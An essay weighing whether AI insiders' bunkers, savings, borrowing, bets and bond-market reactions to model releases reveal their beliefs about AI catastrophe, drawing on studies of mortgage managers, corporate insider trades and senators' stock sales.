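The publicity from a bunker can easily be worth the price to someone who sells AI, even if they expect no disaster. Suppose an executive has a $10 billion stake in a lab, and news of their $10 million bunker convinces investors that the lab's technology is very powerful. If the lab's value rises by 0.1%, the executive's stake gains $10 million, enough to cover the bunker's cost.

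A hidden hedge is better evidence of what its owner expects than a public one, because the owner gets no publicity from it. But someone who has stored three years of food has good reason to hide it from the neighbours, whatever disaster they fear. Secrecy therefore makes it less likely that someone bought a shelter for show, though it doesn't establish that they fear AI.

Rob Price interviewed a researcher at a small AI safety lab in the San Francisco Bay Area for a Business Insider report, which Huxiu republished in Chinese in October 2026. The researcher, who asked to go by the name Henry, thought there was about a 50% chance that within a few years AI would become powerful enough to threaten everyone's survival. He was preparing a shelter against germs that an advanced AI might create or help someone create. The design was a ready-made tent normally used for growing plants indoors. The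 air pressure inside is kept higher than outside so that air leaks out and not in, and several high-grade filters stacked over the air intake catch the germs.

Henry expected to pay less than $10,000, including three years of food. His wealth isn't public, but if he were in the invented saver's position, a $10,000 tent would have a threshold of 13%. The same report says a company called Fonix sells finished shelters of this kind for $39,000 and has taken advance orders. The saver's threshold for one of those would be 52%. These purchases could therefore reveal much more than a billionaire's bunker, although the filters would also stop a natural virus.

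A statement can be far less informative than a purchase. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still inform people when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as when a passenger warns a driver about a cyclist. It's harder to rely on when the speaker has something to sell.

Anthropic had more at stake in what it wrote in its share prospectus. Before the filing, The State of AI, a little-known website, argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until the company's officers had to sign a document for regulators. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledged in the published version that people worry about existential risk even "within our organization". The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophic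 AI accident.

But legal incentives mostly encourage companies to list more risks in a prospectus. Investors can sue if a company leaves out an important risk, but the company has little to fear from listing an unlikely one. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. The prospectus is good evidence that people at Anthropic take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is, because a lawyer would recommend a warning that AI "could" be catastrophic whether the probability was 1% or 50%.

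### Is the talk of doom marketing?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, he insisted that this was not a "marketing stunt". Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

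Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell something. Companies that want some of the highest valuations in history need investors to believe that their technology is uniquely powerful. Warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful, and also capable of everyday work such as handling emails.

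Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", meaning criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. It accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that the danger also gives a lab a reason to carry on, because if someone is going to build the technology, it should be someone conscientious.

Others suspect the labs talk about extinction to distract lawmakers. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points to a September 2023 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. She repeated the words of an open letter about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to the article, she pushed to weaken much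 of the EU's AI Act. This shows that talk of extinction can accompany weak regulation, but not that the executives planned this.

The best reply is Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, which looks for people who give the same warnings without having the same incentives. There are plenty:

- In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.
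- Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger and put the chance of catastrophe at between 10% and 50%.
- Dario Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in the technology industry.
- Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too.

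The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer, and because the question covered outcomes other than extinction. In an earlier survey discussed on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, only about a third of researchers gave a probability of 10% or more. Still, that is a lot of worried people with nothing to sell. Kokotajlo's decision is stronger evidence of sincerity, because it was costly in Spence's sense. Someone who thought the danger was invented would have had good reason to sign and keep the money.

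The marketing theory also predicts that companies will warn investors most loudly, which doesn't fit Anthropic's prospectus very well. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly there and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Mills calls the same risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Both can be right, since the language is extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's staff say.

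Altman's record is similar. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts two of his statements. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2023 he told Congress about concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity instead, although he signed a public statement about extinction the same year.

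Most heads of other technology companies played down fears about AI. If frightening people reliably sold AI, they would presumably have tried it too. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, Amazon's Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. A reader of Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, an essay that accuses the labs of "doom trolling", points out that fossil-fuel companies hid the harm their products caused, but suspects that AI companies share their aim of attracting investment.

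People who keep building AI can sincerely believe the warnings about it, despite the common objection that they would stop if they did. Noahpinion suggests that they may think someone else will build it anyway, or they may hope that if it doesn't kill them, it will make them immortal.

So Alexander is right that the warnings are not a hoax, but Serazio's more modest claim still holds. Amodei can have believed in the danger since 2013 and still run a company that benefits when people think its models are immensely powerful. Investors may also prefer founders whose sincere beliefs make the product sound important, in which case the marketing works without anyone lying. As noted on the book's website, whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether talking about the danger is profitable.

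Even a sincere probability estimate can be hard to interpret. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, a "10%" chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas most people would never board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. A purchase is less vague because the buyer has to decide how much to spend, though buying a shelter can't show whether the buyer expects extinction.

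### What an informative hedge would look like

Five features make a hedge more informative about its owner's view of AI:

- **It is costly relative to the owner's wealth.** A tenth of someone's savings implies a much higher threshold than a thousandth of a billionaire's fortune.
- **It is specific to AI.** Otherwise a fear of nuclear war or pandemics could explain it just as well.
- **The owner began it recently.** Only a recent purchase can reflect what the owner knows about recent models.
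- **The owner hid it.** The owner then can't have bought it to impress investors or friends.
- **It conflicts with what the owner says in public.** An executive who tells everyone that AI is safe but quietly prepares for an AI disaster is acting against their own sales pitch.

The features are much more informative together than separately. Zuckerberg has publicly dismissed fears of an AI takeover and kept the work on his Kauai estate secret. But a shelter that would also be useful in a hurricane doesn't contradict anything he has said about AI, and it costs him a tiny fraction of his fortune.

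Henry's shelter has more of the features of a revealing hedge than any billionaire's. He built it with AI in mind, he concealed his name, and according to Huxiu's summary he later bought land in California for a more permanent structure, which must have cost much more than a tent. The shelter doesn't conflict with his stated views, since he works on AI safety and gives a third of his income to charities in the field. A similar hedge by a lab executive who publicly plays down the danger would be much more revealing, but no such case is known.

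## Do insiders save, borrow and bet as if they expected upheaval?

No investment will benefit its owner if AI kills everyone, but someone who expects that can still change when they spend their money. If nobody is alive in 2050, savings for that year are useless and nobody will collect debts due then. So this person should spend sooner, save less and borrow for the longest term a lender will allow.

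Someone who expects AI to make them rich also has reason to spend and borrow now, because they will have more money later. But they will still be alive when the debt comes due, so they need assets that rise in the boom.

| What the person expects | Saving | Borrowing | What to own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Less | More, for as long as possible | Nothing helps |
| A boom that they share in | Less | More, against future wealth | AI shares |
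| Displacement that ends their wages | More | Less | AI shares |
| Disruption | More | Less, since income may stop | Supplies and hard assets |

Saving and borrowing can therefore carry information about a fear of extinction, which a shelter can't.

### Why hope and fear should both raise interest rates

If enough people expected either extinction or a boom, there would be more borrowers and fewer savers, and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economics researchers, made this argument in January 2023 about real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. It rests on a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

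*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *σg*

*r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *δ* is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, and *σ* measures how much people want to smooth their consumption over time. Chow and colleagues include extinction risk in *ρ*, but separating it makes its effect easier to see.

With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If growth jumps to 30%, the rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 10% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is about 13%.

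Adding the terms works only for small risks. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If that person borrows $10 at 0%, they expect to repay only $5. The loan stops being a bargain only at an interest rate of 100%, when they owe $20 but have a 50% chance of being alive to pay it, so they expect to repay the $10 they borrowed.

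Nobody is certain about either future, so the researchers also modeled uncertainty. In their model, transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, or about a 63% chance in all. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The model's 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never arrives.

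An increase of only three points is consistent with such an extreme prospect. Suppose investors think there is a 50% chance that a dollar in 30 years will be worth nothing to them, because they will be either dead or extremely rich. They will pay half as much for a bond that matures then, which adds only about 2.3 points to its yearly return.

The real 30-year interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. If investors had believed there was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, the rate should have been 13 percentage points higher. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the bond market was badly wrong.

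The evidence on growth is better than the evidence on extinction. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth. Nobody can measure how the risk of extinction has changed, so the evidence on that risk comes from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives, and people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

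### Why low rates may not mean calm investors

Few investors hold strong views about extinction, and those who do have little reason to trade on them. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the 2023 essay, pointed out that no financial analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. An analyst can profit within months from finding an underpriced share, but the only advice that follows from a correct prediction of the end of the world is that clients should enjoy their money.

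Betting on higher rates also ties up capital for years. Investors usually do it by shorting long-term bonds, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. By the rule of thumb in the essay, a 3-point rise in rates would cut the price of one fund of long-term bonds by 60%. A short seller would gain a lot if that happened next year, but if it took ten years, the gain would be less than 5% a year before the cost of holding the position. A temporary fall in rates could also force the investor to close the position early, and if a hostile AI took over suddenly, the bet would never pay. Chow and colleagues reply that a pessimist can still gain by borrowing and spending, which doesn't depend on other investors ever changing their minds.

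Growth is also less certain to raise interest rates than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), accepts that growth need not raise rates if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want, because an extra dollar would then still be valuable even to the rich. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's.

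Uncertainty pushes rates down because people save in case things go badly. If the formula allows for uncertainty and *σ* is 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in growth would lower the rate by 2 points. The risk of a survivable disaster has a similar effect, so investors who feared disruption might well buy government bonds and push rates down.

The displacement of workers may be the biggest problem for the theory. Caleb Maresca of New York University has modelled an economy in which AI automates most human labour. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The gains go to owners of risky assets, while people who rely on safe bonds expect to consume less.

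Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that inequality would matter less than this, because the newly rich would own most of the wealth and want to borrow against their future income. Which side is right depends on who sets the price of safe bonds, and economists haven't settled that. Low real interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect imminent extinction or a boom that most people share, but poor evidence about whether they expect displacement or disruption.

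### What happens to bonds when labs release models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US government bond yields moved around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it to maturity. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

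They then used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where users predict when general AI will arrive, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 encouraging releases.

To check for coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi drew thousands of sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that a result as strong as the one for the 17 releases would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, and 4% of the time in a 30-day window.

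The yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory would predict a rise. In the simplest model, the fall implies that the average release led investors to lower either their forecast of yearly consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for faster AI progress to lower either one.

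Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI enriches people who save a lot and want somewhere safe to put the money. A third is that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The effect probably isn't permanent. If it were, thirty declines of a tenth of a point would have lowered long-term yields by 3 points, but yields rose over the period, so other news would have had to push them up by more than that. The sample is also small, and 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. The result holds if any one date is removed, including GPT-4's release four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but it can lose statistical significance if two or three are removed.

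*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. Investors seem to react to AI, but nobody can yet say confidently what they expect it to do.

### Where real rates stand now

Long-term real rates have risen a good deal since the 2023 essay. The ten-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026) and 2.95% a few days later (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). In August, 30-year inflation-protected government bonds sold at auction with a real yield of 2.973%, which *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (TipsWatch, 2026) calls the highest in nearly 25 years.

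The 30-year rate was about 1.4 percentage points higher in August than at the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points to the 30-year rate, and a 45% chance adds 3. If AI explained the whole rise, investors would be putting the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at roughly a quarter.

But AI probably explains only part of the rise in yields. TipsWatch attributes most of the 2026 rise to an inflation shock. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that the increase in ten-year yields since February has been mostly in real rates, so investors aren't simply demanding compensation for expected inflation. They may expect the central bank to keep rates high to fight inflation. AI could also raise rates even if nobody expects upheaval, because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres.

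Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier labs, expect AGI within one to four years. If bond investors shared that view and expected AGI to be transformative, real rates would be well above 10% by the model's estimate. An insider who holds both views can therefore borrow at a rate set mostly by people who disagree.

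### Betting on the end of the world

Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks the danger of extinction from AI is fanciful, found a way to bet on it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for many years. Caplan paid first, giving Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface at that time.

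The money doubles in just under 13 years, which implies a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real rates would stay below that level.

Taken at face value, the bet implies a high probability of doom. If Yudkowsky discounted future money at the 3% rate in the first example of the Ramsey rule, $100 in 2017 was worth as much to him as $147 in 2030. He would then expect to gain from the bet only if he put the chance of doom above 27%. If he valued a dollar equally in both years, the threshold would be 50%.

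One problem with taking Yudkowsky's bet at face value is that it is really a loan, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a comment. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed from a bank for less than 5.5% above inflation, the bank loan was better whatever he believed, because he wouldn't have to repay that after the end of the world either. If he couldn't, the bet was cheaper than a bank loan, and even an optimist might have accepted it.

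The other problem is that Yudkowsky said he made the bet to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" to keep the world going. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan had a perfect record. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. The stake was only $100, and he isn't an insider, since he doesn't work for or invest in a leading AI company.

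In 2026 Caplan found a second taker, Greg Colburn, who accepted much more expensive terms than the first. Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he paid Colburn $250 and will get back $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. That implies a real annual interest rate of 19% to 26%, depending on when in 2026 they agreed. Few people with good credit would pay that much for an ordinary loan, so this bet is better evidence of sincere belief than the first, though it is also small.

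Caplan also bet with Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI and later joined Anthropic. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes drastically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. The bet puts Karnofsky's forecast on record, but it isn't much of a hedge, because $5,000 would mean little to him after an enormous boom and might be impossible to collect after a collapse.

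### What insiders do with their own money and lives

A sincere fear of extinction may have little effect on someone's savings. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, an estimate that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger considers too low, is about 1% a year. That is roughly a 60-year-old American's risk of dying within the year, and plenty of 60-year-olds save. Someone who saw a 50% chance of extinction within five years would put the risk at about 13% a year and have a much stronger reason to stop saving.

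The best-known statements about retirement come from safety advocates, not lab executives. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, reports that Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Yudkowsky, doesn't put money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Wong that by the time he could draw on retirement savings he expected everything to be automated, if people were still here. Hendrycks has advised xAI, so he is closer to being an insider than Soares is. His reason combines the possibility that people will be gone with full automation, which could make retirement savings unnecessary without anyone dying.

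According to *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager, 2026), Elon Musk has made a more optimistic version of the same prediction, saying that AI will create such abundance that people won't need to save for retirement in a decade or two. His own finances can't show whether he would act on this prediction, because he has never had to live on a pension and most of his fortune is in companies he controls.

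Some testimony also suggests that this behaviour goes beyond a few famous people. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) mentions people so convinced that AGI is imminent that they neglect "saving and childbearing". Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI when he wrote this and may have met such people there, but the essay gives no names or numbers. He and his co-author thought these people were wrong.

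The family lives of the most prominent insiders are at most weak evidence that they don't expect upheaval. Altman became a father in 2025, two years after he signed the statement about extinction, and Musk has had several children since founding xAI. But people also have children during wars. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe still sees an 80% chance of a normal or wonderful life for the child, and may not want to wait until the question is settled.

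Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, may have made the most revealing financial decision. Chow and colleagues say he wrote publicly that he was or had been short 30-year government bonds. That is the trade they recommend based on their theory. The position would have gained from the later rise in rates whether or not AI contributed to that rise, and nobody can tell how confident he was without knowing the position's size.

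Hardly anyone seems to borrow heavily because of AI. Caplan says he has never met a doomer who claims to, and argues that they would if they took their own view seriously. But even someone who takes it seriously may have little reason to borrow, because ordinary people can't borrow large sums for decades without making payments in the meantime. If someone takes out a $500,000 mortgage at 7% for 30 years and the world ends after ten, they escape about $429,000 of remaining debt, but have already paid the bank about $399,000. If the world doesn't end, they may lose the house.

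### Is there a survey?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how AI lab staff save, borrow or plan their families. The nearest substitute, the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, covers American workers in general. It draws on a national panel of about 1,300 household heads surveyed in December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after adjusting for income, age and other factors.

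This is surprising, because people who fear for their wages have good reason to save more. The researchers suggest that some may already have been short of money, so the finding probably doesn't mean that they expect the world to end. In 2025, 35% of workers whose pay bought less than the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could still afford the same things. High earners and workers who used AI in their jobs were less likely to expect this, and lab employees usually fit both descriptions.

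### Do these choices reveal more than shelters?

Saving, borrowing and betting could reveal more about people's expectations than shelters do, especially for people who aren't already rich. A researcher on an ordinary salary who stops saving for retirement will be poorer for decades if the upheaval never comes. People can also cut their savings by a tenth or stop saving altogether, so the size of the cut is better evidence of how strongly they expect upheaval than whether they own a shelter.

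Retirement saving reveals almost as little about wealthy insiders' expectations as a bunker does. An American employee can put up to $24,500 of pay into a workplace retirement account in 2026, less than a thousandth of the average Anthropic employee's reported $44 million in equity. Someone with that much stock may skip the account simply because they don't need it.

There is less evidence about insiders' saving than about their shelters. It consists of a few interviews, one reported bond trade and some very small bets, and most of the people involved don't work at AI labs. Even good data on saving would be hard to interpret without data on what people own. A lab employee who stops saving but keeps every share may expect to be rich, while one who sells the shares and spends the proceeds is more likely to be afraid.

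## Have insiders' private dealings been informative in other fields?

Insiders' beliefs are useful to others only if insiders judge the future well. Nobody can check that for transformative AI yet, but researchers can in finance and politics, where records show what well-placed people bought and sold before prices moved. The results are mixed. Company directors' trades have often predicted their own company's share price, but managers closely involved in the American mortgage business bought more houses shortly before the housing crash.

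### Mortgage managers and their own homes

Securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling investors a claim on the repayments, helped to finance the American housing boom that ended in 2007. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) asked whether people who worked in securitisation saw the crash coming. They used public records to trace the homes that 400 mid-level managers in the field owned between 2000 and 2010. Most of the managers came from the list of people registered for the industry's main conference in early 2006.

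They also traced two comparison groups of 400. The first were analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. These analysts worked at similar firms and also earned more during the boom, which matters because a big bonus can lead someone to buy a bigger house whatever they think of the market. The second were lawyers of similar age in the same places who didn't specialise in property.

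Buying a home is a good test of belief because homes are expensive and the owner bears the loss if prices fall. The managers paid about $760,000 on average and reported incomes of about $350,000 on their mortgage applications. A manager who privately expected a crash might have kept selling mortgage securities for the bonus, but would be unlikely to have bought a second home at the top of the market.

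In 2005 the managers bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12.1 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers wasn't. The managers didn't sell early either, and they sold homes less often than the analysts in every year from 2004 to 2006.

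Cheng and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2010 the managers' trading had left them 3.8% worse off than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000, compared with 2.0% for the analysts. Managers at firms that issued mortgage securities did worse than those at firms that invested in them. Employees of the firms whose shares later fell furthest, such as Lehman Brothers, also did worse than those at the firms whose shares held up best.

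The study can't rule out that some managers protected themselves in another way, such as betting against homebuilders' shares, because property records don't cover a household's other investments. The managers also weren't subprime borrowers, so we can learn little from their homes about what they thought of the riskiest loans. The study covers only one crash, and the managers may have failed to foresee it even though they judged the evidence sensibly.

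Still, it is a reason not to be reassured by calm insiders. If lab employees keep their shares and buy family houses in San Francisco, that is decent evidence that they don't expect a disaster soon, but much weaker evidence that no disaster is coming. Cheng and colleagues suspect that groupthink may have made some of the managers too optimistic, though in an AI lab it could just as easily exaggerate fear.

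Someone could use the same method to look for remote land owned by AI insiders, starting from the attendance list of a machine-learning conference, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Routine and irregular trades by company insiders

In American securities law, a company's insiders are its directors, senior officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of its shares. They must report their trades, but they make most of them for ordinary reasons, such as paying a tax bill or diversifying. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2012) presents a simple way to exclude many of these ordinary trades.

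They used trades from 1986 to 2007 and classified only people who had traded in each of the three previous years. Those who had traded in the same calendar month in at least three consecutive years counted as routine traders, and the rest as "opportunistic". Routine traders made 55% of the classifiable trades.

Two directors of the same large company, whom the paper calls Mr Smith and Mr Johnson, illustrate the difference. Mr Smith traded every April, and in the month after his April 1997 sale the share price rose by 3.2%. Mr Johnson traded at no particular time of year. In the month after he sold in December, the shares fell by 12.6% as the company reported losing customers and news broke of a state investigation.

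Across the whole sample, returns in the month after irregular purchases were 0.90 percentage points higher than after insider trades in general, and returns after irregular sales were 0.78 points lower. For routine trades the differences were 0.14 and 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from chance. An investor who bought what the irregular traders bought and bet against what they sold would have earned about 0.8% a month beyond the normal reward for risk, while doing the same with routine traders would have earned no reliable extra return.

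The irregular trades also predicted earnings announcements and other company news. The extra returns built up for about six months and didn't reverse, which suggests the traders knew something real about the business. The best-informed traders were less senior insiders who lived near the company, rather than chief executives or finance chiefs.

The evidence is weaker for sales than for purchases. Biggerstaff, Cicero and Wintoki (2020) note that early studies found sales informative too, but that the result disappeared when later researchers allowed for company size, valuation and recent price movements. The classification also leaves out about two-thirds of insider trades, because most insiders hadn't traded in three consecutive years. Trades made on a regular schedule may also draw on inside information. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Alan Jagolinzer which found that executives who publicly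 commit to trading plans tended to start selling plans before bad news and cancel them before good news.

These are averages over a very large number of trades. Many shares move by 5% or more in an ordinary month, so an average effect of less than 1% makes any one trade a poor clue. An AI executive's purchase of a ranch is an even poorer clue, because outsiders have no average from similar purchases to help them interpret it.

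### Executives who hedge their own shares

Some executives keep their shares but pay to limit the loss if the price falls. In 1994, Lorne Weil, chief executive of the lottery-equipment company Autotote, signed a contract with a bank that protected him against any fall in the price of 500,000 of his shares, worth $13.4 million. The stated purpose was to diversify. The share price then fell by 20%.

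Executives now mostly use other contracts, including collars and prepaid forwards, both of which are private hedges in the strict sense. In a collar, the executive gives up gains above a ceiling in exchange for protection below a floor. Suppose a share costs $100, the floor is $90 and the ceiling is $120. If the price falls to $60, the executive still gets $90, and if it rises to $150, the executive gets only $120. A prepaid forward has a similar effect, but the executive receives a large sum immediately and hands over shares later.

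Jagolinzer, Matsunaga and Yeung (2007), in *An Analysis of Insiders' Use of Prepaid Variable Forward Transactions*, studied 203 prepaid forwards. On average, each covered 30% of the insider's wealth in the company, or $22 million, much more than a typical sale. Insiders tended to enter these contracts after the company had done well, and its earnings and share returns were weaker afterwards. The researchers concluded that neither ordinary reversals after a large rise in the share price nor investors' reaction to learning of the contract explained the pattern.

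*Insiders’ Use of Hedging Instruments* (2009) is a larger study, covering more than 2,000 hedges by over 1,000 insiders between 1996 and 2006. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy compared each company's shares with those of similar-sized companies in the same industry. Besides collars and forwards, the study includes exchange funds, in which executives from many companies pool their shares and each receives a stake in the pool.

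| Type of hedge | Average part of holding hedged | Return in the year before, relative to similar companies | Return in the year after, relative to similar companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collar | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Prepaid forward | 28% | +17% | −8% |
| Exchange fund | 9% | +37% | +11% |

Exchange funds also followed a steep rise in the share price, but the shares went on to do well. One likely reason is that an exchange fund is a poor way to escape bad news due next quarter. It can take months to assemble because executives from many companies have to agree on its terms, whereas an executive can arrange a collar alone with a bank.

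Bettis and colleagues marked their 2009 draft as preliminary, so its exact figures deserve some caution. The published version, *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2015), keeps the main distinction: insiders seem to time collars and forwards strategically but use exchange funds mainly to diversify.

Even collars were far from a reliable sign that the executive would need the protection. A year after the contract began, the share price was below the floor in only about 52% of cases.

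Building a shelter is more like joining an exchange fund than using a collar. The owner has to find land, get permission and wait for builders, so they usually decide to build long before anyone could know about a particular model or accident. A lab employee who bought a finished country house and moved in within two weeks would be acting more like an executive with a collar.

### Senators before the COVID-19 crash

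Richard Burr's share sales in February 2020 look more like a hedge against a social catastrophe than anything the executives did. Burr chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time. On 12 February he moved about three-quarters of the holdings in an account shared with his wife, nearly $1.2 million, into a fund that invests in US government debt. The Dow Jones closed at a record high that day, and the market crashed soon afterwards.

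These details come from an FBI affidavit that the Los Angeles Times went to court to unseal. *Less-redacted search warrant records shed new light on investigation*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes it. According to the affidavit, Burr avoided an estimated $87,000 in losses. His brother-in-law, Gerald Fauth, sold about $160,000 of shares the next day after a phone call from Burr. The investigator who signed it believed there was probable cause that Burr had used non-public information about what the virus would do to the economy.

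Burr denied wrongdoing and asked for an ethics review of his sales, which Fortune (2020) put at up to $1.7 million. In January 2021 he announced that the Justice Department had finished its investigation, and it brought no charges (Simpson 2021, *Sen. Burr Says DOJ Won't Charge Him Over Stock Sales*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ended its own investigation of him two years later, also without taking action, according to Salisbury Post's *Burr says SEC probe into trading over with 'no action'* (2023). The article also reports that Fauth's lawyer said the SEC's investigation of Fauth had ended without finding insider trading.

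The sale was very well timed, but nobody has established why. Newspapers had been covering the outbreak in China for weeks by then, so an attentive investor could have made the same sale without any official briefing.

Selection is also a problem, because reporters went looking for senators who had sold before the crash. If 5% of senators make a large sale for ordinary reasons in any two-week period, about five of the 100 will have sold in the two weeks before any crash, and all five will seem to have foreseen it.

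The economist Bruce Sacerdote and two students avoided this by examining every senator's trades in listed shares from 2012 to March 2020. Dartmouth's *U.S. Senators’ Stock Picks Do Not Appear to Reflect an Inside Trader’s Edge* (2020) gives their conclusion in its title. In Dartmouth's *Bruce Sacerdote Quoted in NYTimes* (2022), Sacerdote says members of Congress would on average do better with index funds, but he can't rule out "some serious insider trading". An average edge near zero could hide a few well-informed sellers among many poor investors.

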